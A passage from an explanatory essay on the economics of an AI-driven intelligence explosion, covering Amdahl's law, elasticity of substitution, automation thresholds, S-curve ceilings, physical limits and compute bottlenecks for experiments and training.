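Thorstad says in a footnote that falling research productivity concerns what a fixed amount of research effort can achieve. In the software loop, effort isn't fixed, so he also needs evidence that difficulty would grow faster than effort.

His own examples support different conclusions. He cites Moore's law, but chips had an r of about 5, so progress would have accelerated if research effort had grown in proportion to the technology. He also cites agriculture, where corn had a β of at least 4.5, so a loop would fizzle quickly. Research productivity fell in both fields, so the fall alone can't show whether progress in AI software would accelerate or fizzle.

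Thorstad raises a different problem, which concerns how fast intelligence grows. He cites a study of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and the search for oil, in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. This partly reflects the scales used. Under the Elo system, for example, each additional 400 points of lead multiplies a player's expected odds by ten, so a linear rise in Elo is an exponential rise in the odds of winning. The loop depends on how much research the machines can do, and a test score may be a poor guide to that. But if a thousandfold gain in efficiency produced much less than a thousandfold gain in useful research, γ would be below 1 and the loop would be weaker.

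The hypothesis he attacks is also stronger than some of the claims that worry people about AI. *Rebooting the singularity* distinguishes a weak version from the strong one and argues that the weak version is much easier to defend and nearly as worrying for AI safety. Davidson and Houlden's scenario of three years of progress in one year, for instance, would not require machines to become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people.

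Thorstad's most convincing point is that an explosion requires acceleration to last. Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis with the example of Alan Turing, who was only somewhat better at design than the average person but designed a computer, when the average person would have designed nothing important. Thorstad replies that this is a single observation from the beginning of a field, when easy discoveries were plentiful. Estimates of r are better evidence, but they come from only a decade or two of human research, and Eth and Davidson agree that r must eventually fall to zero as software approaches its limits.

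If r is only slightly above 1, it has to stay there for a long time to speed up growth much. With β at 0.5, software has to improve a thousandfold to double its growth rate. With β at 0.2, the same improvement raises the growth rate 16-fold. Eth and Davidson see no good reason to think the limits lie just above human ability, since humans were merely the first species on Earth intelligent enough to do science. That argument suggests there is room to improve beyond the human level, but not that r would stay above 1 as software improves.

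## Can progress explode while people still do part of the research?

Progress can explode while people still do part of the research, but only if extra machine work can make up for slow human work, or if the part left to people keeps shrinking fast enough. If people must always do a fixed set of essential tasks, and the number of people stays the same, machines can speed up research only by a limited factor.

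Most of the dispute is about how much the tasks people still do would slow the rest. In *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, Coey (2026) writes that AI researchers expect large effects on economic growth within decades or even years, while economists publish much smaller estimates. He thinks they differ mainly because economists see bottlenecks as serious constraints.

### Amdahl's law

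The computer designer Gene Amdahl pointed out in 1967 that speeding up one part of a program leaves the rest as slow as before. The same arithmetic applies to research. If machines take over a share f of the work and do it s times as fast as people, the whole project speeds up by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

Suppose a project takes people 100 days, and machines take over 90 days' worth of the work. If the machines are ten times as fast as people, their part takes 9 days and the human part still takes 10, so the project takes 19 days, a speed-up of about 5.3 times. Even if the machines finish instantly, the human part still takes 10 days, so the speed-up can never exceed 10 times.

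In general, the cap is 1/(1−f):

| Share of the work that machines do | Largest possible speed-up |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times |
| 90% | 10 times |
| 99% | 100 times |
| 100% | no limit |

Automating 99% of research instead of 90% raises the cap on the speedup tenfold, the same factor as going from 0% to 90%. The cap disappears only at 100%, which is the simplest argument that full automation is necessary.

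The share f is measured by the time that people would need for the work. An AI system that writes 90% of a laboratory's code has not automated 90% of its research if the researchers spend most of their time choosing experiments and interpreting results. *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (Jones, 2026) gives the example of inverting matrices, which computers do extremely fast, although people still have to decide which matrix to invert.

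Amdahl's law rules out an infinite speed-up while people still do part of the research, but it allows a very large one. At 100 times the usual speed, a year of research takes less than four days. The law also treats f as fixed, but better machines might change it by taking over some of the remaining human work.

If f does stay fixed, the boost to growth fades as research gets harder, and the long-run growth rate is the same as before. The technology still ends up much more advanced. Suppose machines do 90% of the work instantly, which is equivalent to ten times the research effort. With r at 1.2, a central estimate for software, the technology ends up 10^1.2, or about 16, times as advanced as it would otherwise have been. At 99% automation, it ends up about 250 times as advanced.

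### Weak links

Amdahl's law describes tasks done one after another, where speeding up one task does not shorten the others. Economists use a more general measure, the elasticity of substitution, written σ (sigma). When σ is above 1, a large amount of work on some tasks can make up for very little on others. When σ is below 1, the tasks are complements, and the scarcest ones, which economists call weak links, limit the result.

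Aghion and colleagues connect weak links with an observation the economist William Baumol made in 1967. Industries whose productivity rises quickly, such as farming, often shrink as a share of the economy because their products become cheap. Industries that improve slowly, which may include many services, make up a growing share. Economic growth therefore depends increasingly on "what is essential and yet hard to improve".

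The same thing could happen inside research. Computers might run through calculations at almost no cost, and people's judgement about which ones to run would then become the main constraint. Aghion and colleagues consider what happens if machines take over some additional research tasks and automation then stops:

- If σ is below 1, technology gets a boost but its long-run growth rate does not change.
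- If σ is exactly 1, the long-run growth rate rises permanently.
- If σ is above 1, growth explodes under fairly general conditions.

In the last case, growth would explode even without new automation, because researchers would no longer be necessary and accumulating more machines would be enough. This is one reason they regard a σ below 1 as the natural assumption.

Aghion and colleagues also model automation that never stops and never finishes. Every year, machines take over a fixed fraction of the tasks that people still do. The same number of researchers can then concentrate on fewer and fewer tasks. If people do the remaining tasks and machine work is abundant, effective research effort grows at a rate of

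θ / (1 − σ)

where θ (theta) is the rate at which the human share of tasks shrinks. If that share shrinks by 20% a year and σ is 0.5, effective research effort grows by 40% a year. With r at 1, technology also grows by 40% a year, although the number of researchers never changes. That is much faster than population growth could support, but the growth rate is constant, so it is not an explosion.

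### Growth when the last tasks are slow to go

*Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) uses data on past automation to simulate how AI might affect the US economy. It sets σ at 0.3, which makes the weak links very restrictive.

They estimate that machines did 33% of the tasks in US private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023, but the share of income going to owners of capital, such as machines and buildings, rose only from 35% to 42%. Weak links can explain the difference, because the tasks that machines took over became cheap. If σ were 1, every task would keep a constant share of income, so capital's share should have risen much more, unless the newly automated tasks were unusually minor.

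The automation figures came from queries to ChatGPT's Deep Research tool, an approach Jones and Tonetti call a "heroic measurement". In their main estimate, machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the same kind of task. If automation had proceeded at half the estimated speed, this lower bound would fall to 0.1 percentage points. They also cite an estimate by Young, made without ChatGPT, that the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour (σ) is about 0.4 to 0.5.

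To show how restrictive weak links can be, Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if some tasks became infinitely productive. If those tasks now make up a share s of the economy, output rises by a factor of

(1 / (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

When σ is 0.5, the exponent is 1 and the limit on output is the same as Amdahl's cap. Software makes up about 2% of the US economy, so at this σ, infinitely productive software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI became infinitely productive at cognitive work that makes up a third of the economy, output would rise by less than a fifth with σ at 0.3, but would more than triple with σ at 0.75.

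The calculation leaves out any useful work the displaced workers might do instead. If half of all workers moved from cognitive work into the remaining human jobs, and did them equally well, the workforce in those jobs would double. With σ at 0.3, the total gain would be about 48%. That is still small for infinite productivity in a third of the economy, but more than twice the original figure.

Their growth simulations have three possible endings:

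- Machines eventually do every task, and growth explodes.
- The human share of tasks keeps shrinking but never reaches zero, and growth keeps accelerating for at least the next 75 years.
- People always do 3% of the tasks, and growth eventually falls to about 0.5% a year.

If machines keep improving at the pace of US business as a whole, the three paths look the same for the next 75 years. Growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075, and average income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would be with constant growth.

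Jones and Tonetti also simulate an economy in which all machines improve as fast as those in the computer industry. Growth exceeds 6% a year by 2030. If machines eventually do everything, income becomes infinite around 2060, but this explosion comes only when the last weak links are gone. In the blog post *weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), Bayesian Investor notes that growth reaches 13% in 2040 in the fastest scenario, and predicts at least 30% because automation will happen sooner.

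The acceleration is slow mainly because the tasks people still do keep most of the improvement in machines from reaching the economy as a whole. The returns to research are high enough that they could produce an explosion if machines did everything. In the two simulations, 1% more research spending eventually makes machines about 1.4% or 3.3% more productive.

These simulations are less informative about AI research in particular. Jones and Tonetti assume that a single process automates both research and ordinary production. The tasks they expect people to keep for decades include looking after a patient with dementia, rewiring a building and running a kindergarten classroom. An AI company could automate its research without automating any of these.

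### How 13% automation could be enough

Davidson and colleagues model software research, hardware research and the rest of the economy separately, and get much more dramatic results. They calculate how much automation explosive growth would require in each combination of these sectors.

| Where machines take over tasks | Share of tasks at the threshold |
|---|---|
| Hardware research only | 20% |
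| Software and hardware research | 17% |
| All sectors | 13% |
| Software research only | 100% |

Software research alone reaches the threshold at full automation but does not exceed it. In the other rows, people would still be doing more than three quarters of the work when growth became explosive.

Growth explodes in their model if the combined feedback loops are strong enough to overcome diminishing returns. Cunningham and colleagues explain the general test, which uses a matrix of how strongly growth in each input speeds up growth in the others. The loops sustain acceleration when the matrix's dominant eigenvalue, a measure of their combined strength, exceeds 1. If all sectors use the same pool of machine work, the test becomes a simple sum.

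Suppose the supply of machine work rises by 1%. If σ is 1 and machines do a share f of the research in some field, research effort in that field rises by f%. The technology then eventually improves by f × r%. Better software and better chips both add to the supply of machine work. If they eventually add more than the original 1%, growth accelerates. The condition is

r_S · f_S + r_H · f_H > 1

where S stands for software and H for hardware. Values of about 1 for r in software and 5 in hardware reproduce three of the four thresholds:

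- **Hardware only:** 5f has to exceed 1, so f has to exceed 20%.
- **Software and hardware:** 5f + f = 6f has to exceed 1, so f has to exceed 16.7%.
- **Software only:** f itself has to exceed 1, which is impossible, and full automation gives exactly 1.

The threshold for all sectors also depends on an economic loop in which AI raises output and some of the extra output pays for more chips. One can reproduce the 13% figure by assuming that ordinary capital earns a third of income and that the stock of chips grows in line with output.

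The economic loop adds two terms. The first comes from research outside software and hardware, where r is about 0.32. Better technology also leads to more investment, so output eventually rises 1.5 times as much as the technology does, which makes this term 0.32 × 1.5 = 0.48. The second comes from machines taking over ordinary production. If they do a share f of that work, 1% more machine work eventually raises output by f%, so this term is 1. The condition for all sectors is then

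(5 + 1 + 0.48 + 1) · f = 7.48f > 1

which gives a threshold of 13.4%.

In a simulation based on trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues fully automate software research and automate 5% of tasks in the other sectors. A singularity follows within six years. In the same sum, software contributes 1, hardware 0.25, other research 0.02 and production 0.05, for a total of 1.32. Software research alone reaches the threshold of 1, and the 5% automation elsewhere takes the total past it while people still do 95% of the tasks in hardware research.

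The thresholds depend heavily on r. If r in software were 0.5, the total for the same scenario would be 0.82, and growth would slow down instead. Automation in the other sectors would have to rise from 5% to about 8% to make up for it. Forethought's adjusted figure of 3 for the return to human thought in hardware would raise the hardware-only threshold from 20% to 33%. Passing a threshold also doesn't determine how soon growth would become dramatic, because better chips have to be manufactured before anyone can use them.

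The history of chip design is a reason to doubt the low thresholds. Chip companies have used software for decades to lay out and check circuits. If that amounted to a fifth of hardware research, the condition implies that progress in chips should have accelerated, but transistor counts grew at a steady rate from 1971 to 2014. Either software did less than a fifth of the work, or σ was below 1 and software could not make up for the tasks that people still had to do.

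Cunningham and colleagues also describe a loop that could accelerate progress even if people did all the research. More capable AI can increase output, which pays for more training compute, which makes AI more capable. Progress accelerates if each 1% gain in capability eventually pays for enough extra compute to raise capability by more than another 1%. They note that individual AI companies already benefit from this loop, although they expect large economic loops to be slower than those inside research.

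### Why the elasticity of substitution matters so much

The thresholds above assume a σ of 1, while Jones and Tonetti use 0.3. A worked example shows how much this matters.

Suppose machines do half of the research tasks and people do the other half. Let m be the amount of machine work on each automated task and h the amount of human work on each human task, both starting at 1. Economists often combine them with the formula

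research effort = [f·m^ρ + (1−f)·h^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where ρ (rho) is (σ−1)/σ. When σ is 1, the formula becomes m^f · h^(1−f). The table shows total research effort as machine work increases and human work stays at 1.

| Machine work | σ = 2 | σ = 1 | σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4.3 | 3.2 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 30 | 10 | 1.98 |
| 10,000 | 2,550 | 100 | 2.00 |
| No limit | no limit | no limit | 2 |

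When σ is 0.5, machine work can at most double research effort, which is the limit Amdahl's law gives for 50% automation. When σ is 1, research effort rises with the square root of machine work, without limit. When σ is 2, research effort eventually rises almost in proportion to machine work, as it would if people were unnecessary.

The feedback loop depends on how much research effort rises when machine work rises by another 1%. At the start, research effort rises by 0.5% in all three cases. After machine work has increased a hundredfold, research effort rises by 0.91% when σ is 2, still 0.5% when σ is 1, and 0.01% when σ is 0.5.

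Suppose the research is on hardware and r is 5. At the start, the loop's strength is 5 × 0.5 = 2.5 in all three cases, well above the threshold of 1. After the hundredfold increase, it is about 4.5 when σ is 2 and still 2.5 when σ is 1, but only 0.05 when σ is 0.5. The same 50% automation therefore sustains an explosion if σ is 1 or more, but not if σ is 0.5.

Even when σ is 0.5, progress accelerates at first. The loop falls below the threshold only after machine work has increased fourfold. Cunningham and colleagues call such a temporary acceleration a growth spurt. In their example, training an AI system requires two algorithms, and AI can improve only one of them. If each uses half of the computing power, even infinite progress on that one can at most double overall efficiency. People watching the beginning of a spurt could easily mistake it for an explosion.

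Nobody has a reliable estimate of σ for AI research. Whitfill and Wu tried to measure how easily researchers and computing power for experiments can replace each other, but Cunningham and colleagues report that the result was inconclusive. Estimates for the whole economy are well below 1, but they cover many kinds of work unlike AI research. A σ below 1 still seems more plausible for research tasks because, for example, a team can't make up for badly chosen experiments by writing unlimited amounts of code.

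If the elasticity of substitution (σ) between people and computing power is low, even full automation may not remove the bottleneck, because machine researchers would also need computing power for their experiments and a shortage could hold them up too.

### How fast automation has to advance

In the example with a σ of 0.5, automation stays at 50% however good the machines become. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent explosive growth if automation advances fast enough. Machines can then take over the limiting tasks before those tasks slow everything else down.

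Suppose σ is still 0.5, but machines take over more tasks as machine work becomes abundant. People move to the remaining tasks, so each gets more human attention.

| Total machine work | Share of tasks that machines do | Research effort |
|---|---|---|
| Starting level | 50% | 1 |
| 10 times | 76% | 4.3 |
| 100 times | 91% | 30 |
| 10,000 times | 99% | 2,550 |

In this example, research effort rises exactly as much as it did when σ was 2 and automation stayed at 50%. Individual tasks are still complements, but machines can replace people by taking over whole tasks. Jones and Tonetti make the same distinction. In their model, σ no longer describes how easily capital can replace labour once automation can adjust.

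The equations in Aghion and colleagues' chapter also show how fast is fast enough. Suppose every 1% increase in machine work reduces the share of tasks left to people by a%. If the human tasks are the bottleneck, research effort rises by a/(1−σ)%, because the same number of people concentrate on fewer tasks. Technology then eventually improves by r times as much. In a software loop with a fixed stock of computers, where machine work rises in proportion to A, progress accelerates if

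a > (1 − σ) / r

With σ at 0.5 and r at 1.2, a has to exceed 0.42, which means that each doubling of machine work has to remove at least a quarter of the tasks that people still do. With σ at 0.3 and the same r, each doubling has to remove a third of them. If r were 5, as in chips, and σ were 0.5, removing only 7% would be enough.

If r is below 1, faster automation cannot make progress explode. Once machines take over tasks so quickly that people are no longer the bottleneck, research effort can rise only in proportion to machine work. An explosion then requires r to exceed 1, as it does under full automation.

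To sustain an explosion, the percentage of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year also has to keep rising as machine work grows faster. If that percentage stays fixed, at 20% for example, the result is the steady exponential growth described earlier. This helps explain why Jones and Tonetti could construct both explosive and non-explosive examples in which the human share of tasks approaches zero without reaching it.

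If people always kept 3% of the tasks, acceleration would eventually stop, but possibly only after a very large gain. In the same equations, research effort can reach about 150 times what the same people could achieve without machines if σ is 0.3, and about 1,100 times if σ is 0.5. Both limits exceed Amdahl's cap of 33 because even complementary tasks can partly replace each other when σ is above zero.

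Keeping automation going at the required pace may be the hardest part. Companies are likely to automate the easiest tasks first, so rapid progress from 50% to 90% does not show that progress from 90% to 99% will be as fast. Cunningham and colleagues mention "lack of taste", a weakness in judging which research is worthwhile, as one reason AI might help with only part of the process. If this judgement were the last bottleneck, more machine work on other tasks would do little to remove it.

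### Feedback with people inside the loop

Burtsev approaches the question without dividing research into human and machine tasks. He breaks down his reproduction number, which has to be above 1 for the feedback to amplify itself, as

reproduction number = (closure × potential gain) / hardening

The potential gain is how much a more capable AI system would speed up later research if there were no obstacles. Closure is the fraction of that gain that remains after testing, approval and integration into the next system. Hardening is how quickly further progress gets harder.

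People can remain in the loop as long as they don't lose too much of the gain. How well the loop works is a separate question from how much of the research is automated. Closure can be high in a laboratory where people review all of the AI's ideas, if they do it efficiently. Full automation doesn't guarantee high closure, because the results may be unreliable or unusable in the next system.

In all of Burtsev's simulations with feedback, half of the potential gain is lost at first, and closure rises as AI improves. In his second-strongest scenario, the reproduction number starts at 1.5, so the process amplifies itself even while half of the gain is lost. AI then takes 2.7 years to go from human-level to superhuman ability, compared with 72 years without feedback.

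In a weaker scenario, the number starts at 0.75 and rises above 1 when about three quarters of the gain survives. It peaks at only about 1.06 because research gets harder as AI approaches a fixed limit on capability. Even this brief, weak amplification helps shorten the same transition to just under 12 years.

Feedback can also speed up progress without becoming self-amplifying. In Burtsev's weakest scenario, the number stays below 1, but AI still reaches superhuman ability about 22 years earlier than it would without feedback.

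The loop can also span several organisations. Suppose two laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.8 from their own work, and each receives another 0.4 from the other's discoveries. Neither laboratory could sustain amplification by itself, but together they have a reproduction number of 1.2. In one of Burtsev's scenarios, three organisations, each below 1 on its own, share their advances so effectively that AI goes from human-level to superhuman ability in 2.8 years.

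These results show that self-amplification can occur while people are still involved, but not that this is likely, because the feedback strengths are illustrative. Burtsev also assumes in his main scenarios that closure rises with capability, though he acknowledges that human review and experimental capacity could become bottlenecks as AI produces more research. Such bottlenecks would be another form of the weak-link problem. If reviewers could check only a fixed number of ideas, closure would fall as AI produced more of them, and the reproduction number could drop below 1.

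### When full automation is required

Ord's theorem implies that a literal singularity requires full automation if every new generation of AI would otherwise have to wait for a human step of some minimum length. If σ is below 1, a literal singularity also requires the human share of essential tasks to fall to zero by the time it occurs, although people could still do some of them at any time before that. If machines permanently stopped taking over tasks before the share reached zero, a fixed number of people would limit research effort, and acceleration would end.

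A finite explosion does not require full automation. If σ is 1 or more, partial automation can sustain acceleration, and the share of tasks that must be automated depends on r in each field. If σ is below 1, acceleration can continue through very large gains as long as machines keep taking over the remaining tasks fast enough. The economic loop could in principle produce acceleration even if people did all the research, provided better AI earned enough to pay for much more computing power.

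A large one-off jump in the pace of progress is possible even if people always do some of the research. If λ is 0.6, some of the extra effort is wasted, and making progress ten times as fast takes about 46 times as much research effort. By Amdahl's law, that requires machines to do at least 98% of the work. With β at 0.5, progress would return to its original pace only after the technology had improved a hundredfold. Such a jump could compress years of research into months, though it would not be self-sustaining.

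The claim that an explosion requires machines to do all the research is therefore too strong. A more defensible claim is that if research tasks are complements, people's share of them must keep shrinking for as long as progress keeps accelerating.

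## Could progress hit a hard ceiling?

Any technology with a best possible version must eventually stop improving, whether people or machines do the research. For AI, the physical limits appear very far away. Shortages of computing power or data could end an explosion much sooner, even if machines did all the research.

### Why a ceiling is hard to see coming

A technology approaching a ceiling often follows an S-curve. The simplest version is the logistic curve:

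dx/dt = k·x·(1 − x/M)

Here x is the level of the technology, M is its ceiling, and k is the growth rate it would have without a ceiling. The factor in brackets is the share of the ceiling not yet reached. When x is 1% of M, this factor is 0.99, so growth is almost exactly exponential. When x reaches half of M, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half of k. The absolute gain per year peaks at that point and shrinks afterward.

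The table compares four technologies that all start at 1, with k at 10% a year.

| Ceiling | 10 years | 20 years | 30 years | 50 years | 80 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.3 | 4.5 | 6.9 | 9.4 | 10.0 |
| 100 | 2.7 | 6.9 | 17 | 60 | 97 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 | 7.3 | 20 | 129 | 749 |
| None | 2.7 | 7.4 | 20 | 148 | 2,981 |

After 20 years, the technologies with ceilings of 100 and 1,000 are only 6% apart, although one will end up ten times as advanced as the other. *Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that we can learn a lot about the growth rate, k, from early data on an S-curve, but very little about the ceiling, M. It also describes curves that stay perfectly exponential until halfway to the ceiling. On those curves, even unlimited, error-free data would not help us estimate the ceiling until growth began to slow.

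Forecasters have often tried to predict when growth will level off. In 1956, M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but it kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted about 14 million COVID-19 infections worldwide, but by September 2021 the true number was at least ten times as high. Sandberg and colleagues point out that such forecasts typically put the curve's midpoint close to the present. *Forecasting* (2020), a review of forecasting methods, explains that fitting programs make the curve flatten as early and as low as the data allow, and noisier data allow it to flatten sooner.

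*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) fits S-curves to METR's time horizons, separating the abilities of basic language models from the gains that come from training them to reason at length. It puts the midpoint for basic abilities just after September 2024 and the midpoint for reasoning in the near future, so it forecasts a plateau soon. But a fitted S-curve tends to have its midpoint near the present even when the real one is much later. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), which criticises METR's plot, the plot still showed exponential growth when METR added Claude Mythos in May 2026, though a few more months of growth can't rule out a ceiling.

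### From candles to LEDs

Lighting efficiency has a known physical maximum, so we can check how close lighting has come to it. Efficiency is usually measured in lumens of visible light per watt. Most of the figures below come from Human Progress' *Lighting Costs Near Nothing Now*, which draws on the work of William Nordhaus, the economist who wrote the standard study of lighting, *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality?* (1996). The LED figure comes from a table of US government data in Woodworker Express' *History of Household Lighting*.

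| Light source | Lumens per watt |
|---|---|
| Sesame-oil lamp | 0.06 |
| Spermaceti candle | 0.10 |
| Early town gas lamp | 0.25 |
| Filament bulb, 1883 | 2.6 |
| Filament bulb, 1990 | 14 |
| Compact fluorescent bulb, 1992 | 68 |
| White LED, by 2014 | over 160 |
| Physical maximum, white light | roughly 250–370 |
| Physical maximum, pure green light | 683 |

The limit of 683 lumens per watt follows from the definition of the lumen, which is based on the human eye's sensitivity to green light. White light also contains colours that the eye sees less well, so its limit is lower and depends on how natural the colours of objects have to look.

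The LED is about 1,600 times as efficient as the candle, a gain of more than ten doublings. White light has room for only about one more doubling, and probably less now, since the LED figure is more than a decade old.

Filament bulbs also followed an S-curve. They became only about five times as efficient between 1883 and 1990. Electric lamps in the United Kingdom had already become five times as efficient between 1879 and 1913, according to Visualizing Energy's *How the price of lighting decreased 12,000-fold in the United Kingdom*. Filament bulbs therefore seem to have made most of their progress in about 35 years and very little in the next 75.

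The usual reply to predictions of a ceiling is that when one technology runs out of improvements, another replaces it, so overall progress continues through a series of S-curves. In lighting, compact fluorescent bulbs were almost five times as efficient as filament bulbs in 1992, and LEDs later overtook them. Someone studying only filament bulbs in 1990 might have concluded that lighting had little room left to improve.

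The reply works for limits of a particular design. A filament wastes most of its energy as heat, and an LED avoids this by producing light differently. But no lamp of any design can produce more than 683 lumens per watt. Savings beyond that limit have to come from elsewhere, such as cheaper electricity or switching off lights in empty rooms.

Some parts of AI software have similar limits. Cunningham and colleagues give the example of kernels, the low-level programs that carry out calculations on a chip. If a kernel already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, research can at most double its efficiency. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may still improve much further. An AI system that was good only at optimising kernels would therefore produce only a brief burst of growth.

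### How far away are the physical limits?

AI as a whole has no agreed maximum like the one for lighting. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) makes a rough estimate using effective compute, which is computing power multiplied by software efficiency. The estimate leaves aside regulation and other human obstacles.

| Source of progress | Room for improvement |
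|---|---|
| Better software | 10 trillion times (range: 1 billion to 100 quadrillion) |
| Better chips of the current kind | 200 times |
| Better chips of any ordinary kind | about 3 million times |
| More chips, using energy available on Earth | about 300,000 times |
| More chips, using all the Sun's energy | a further 1 billion times |

For software, they compare AI training with human learning. They estimate that a person's brain performs the equivalent of about 10²⁴ calculations over a lifetime of learning. In early 2025, they extended the trend from GPT-2 to GPT-4 and assumed that OpenAI would train GPT-6 with 10²⁹ calculations. If each calculation were equally useful, software would need to become 100,000 times as efficient to match human learning.

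Progress could continue beyond the level of the human brain. People spend little of their lives studying, and much of the material they learn from is poor. Evolution also had to build a brain that fits inside a skull and runs on food. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill think better data and algorithms could add another factor of between 10,000 and a trillion. Their total of 10 trillion (10¹³) uses the middle of this range on a logarithmic scale.

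The estimate for chips relies on firmer physics. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, so one joule can erase at most about 3 × 10²⁰ bits at ordinary temperatures. If each calculation erases about ten bits, a chip could perform at most 3 × 10¹⁹ calculations per joule. Chips in early 2025 performed about 10¹³, which leaves room for a 3-million-fold improvement in efficiency. Reversible computing, which avoids erasing information, might exceed this limit.

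The limit on chip production is energy. AI chips used about 0.1% to 0.3% of the world's electricity, and that share could perhaps rise a hundredfold. Solar power on Earth could increase the energy supply by another factor of 3,000.

The software figure matters most for a fast explosion but is also the least certain. It depends on a guess about GPT-6 and on treating a brain's calculations as comparable to a computer's. The adjustment for surpassing the brain is a judgement, with a range of eight orders of magnitude. Even the low end of the software estimate allows a billionfold improvement, so the estimate would have to be wrong by a very large factor for the ceiling to be close to current systems.

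### Experiments need computers

Machine researchers could run short of computing power to test their ideas long before software reaches any final limit. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) calls this one of the strongest objections to a software-only explosion. Experiments already use most of the computing power in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that experiments took about 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024, while final training runs took 10%.

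A shortage would matter less if more or better researchers could make up for running fewer experiments. They might choose experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. But some ideas may need large experiments however clever the researchers are.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, add experimental compute to the ideas production function. In their model, σ measures how easily research labour can replace it. If machines can do all the labour and the stock of computers is fixed, the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

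- If σ is above 1, r has to exceed 1, as in the simple software loop.
- If σ is exactly 1, r multiplied by labour's share of the research input has to exceed 1. With a share of one half, r would have to exceed 2.
- If σ is below 1, β has to be negative. A fixed team of people could then cause an explosion too, which they consider fairly implausible.

The estimate of σ is based on how companies responded to prices, using 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek. Computing power became much cheaper relative to salaries between 2014 and 2024. If computers and researchers can easily replace each other, companies should have shifted strongly towards computers.

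The first version of the model uses total experimental compute and gives a σ of 2.58, meaning that companies used about 2.6% more compute per employee for every 1% fall in the price of compute relative to wages. On this estimate, a shortage of experimental compute would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

The second version counts the experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. As those models grow, the same computers can run fewer such experiments, and the price of each one has risen faster than wages. This version gives a σ of −0.10, which is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would add nothing without more experiments.

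In the second version, better algorithms don't relieve the shortage. They make experiments more efficient, but they also make the company's largest models correspondingly more advanced, so the company can run only as many experiments at that level as before. Learning from smaller experiments would help more, because a team that can learn as much from models a thousandth of the size can run a thousand times as many tests. Whitfill and Wu treat this ability as fixed, but machine researchers might keep improving it.

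The data are too weak to show which of the two answers is right. Because experimental compute is mostly secret, Whitfill and Wu assumed that it was always one third of training compute, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. The estimate that OpenAI used 90% for experiments and 10% for final training implies a ratio of nine to one, although the estimate and the press report may define training differently. Assuming the wrong ratio would do no harm if the true ratio were constant, but a changing ratio could distort both results. The second would be especially affected, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

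This uncertainty also affects other forecasts. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, acceleration becomes self-sustaining in 49% of simulations with a fixed stock of computers. But the model includes only the compute that runs the machine researchers, and explicitly leaves out shortages of compute for experiments and training, either of which would presumably lower the percentage.

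### Algorithms that need scale

A shortage of computing power for training could also limit the gains from better algorithms. Some of the best algorithms are only slightly better than older ones in small training runs but vastly better in large ones. If training runs stopped growing, part of what looks like progress in algorithms would stop too.

An earlier study estimated that better algorithms made language model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to trace this gain to particular inventions. They removed improvements from a small model one at a time and measured how much more computation it needed to perform equally well.

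Most of the improvements individually raised training efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they gave a 7.9-fold gain, less than the 21.7-fold gain expected from multiplying their separate effects. Including published estimates for other inventions brought the total to about 76-fold, still far below 22,000-fold.

Much of the difference seems to come from scale. The Transformer, introduced in 2017, replaced an older design called the LSTM and is the basis of most current language models. Gundlach and colleagues found in experiments that Transformers were 7.9 times as efficient as LSTMs at an easy performance target and 29 times as efficient at a harder one that took more computation. Extending the trend to the larger training runs of 2017 gives a factor of about 77.

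At the scale of 2023 training runs, the estimated efficiency gain from all the inventions is 3,360-fold. Measured logarithmically, 88% of that gain comes from the move to Transformers and a better balance between model size and the amount of training data. Both changes become more valuable as training runs grow, so companies gained efficiency each year partly by using the same inventions on a larger scale.

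The measured rate of algorithmic progress depends on the older design used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of increasingly large models that all use the same modern design. The models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but their advantage over ordinary Transformers stays at twofold, so by that comparison there is no progress.

The large figures are extrapolations. The biggest model in the experiments had 29 million adjustable parameters, tiny by current standards, and a small error in the trend for LSTMs would change the result considerably. The study also stops at 2023, before companies made large gains by training models to reason. But the basic finding, that some algorithms gain more from scale than others, comes from direct measurements.

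The dependence of efficiency gains on scale could make a large difference to r. Cunningham and colleagues put r at about 1 because they estimate that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled each year. With the same growth in effort, the 3,360-fold gain over 11 years implies an r of about 0.7, and the 76-fold gain for small models implies about 0.4. The estimate of 0.4 is probably too pessimistic for a leading AI company, because its fixed stock of computers would be very large and a new design could bring large gains straight away. Still, this dependence on scale is another reason to suspect that historical estimates of r are too high for a fixed stock of computers.

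Cunningham and colleagues use a toy model to show how bad the problem could be. The usual assumption is that capability equals algorithmic efficiency, A, multiplied by training compute, T, so better algorithms can always make up for a lack of computers. In the toy model, capability is instead

C = min(A, T) · T

The term min(A, T) means whichever of the two is smaller. Better algorithms help only until A reaches T, as this example shows:

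| Level of algorithms (A) | Capability when T = 100 | Capability when T = 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 20,000 |
| 200 | 10,000 | 40,000 |
| 1,000 | 10,000 | 40,000 |

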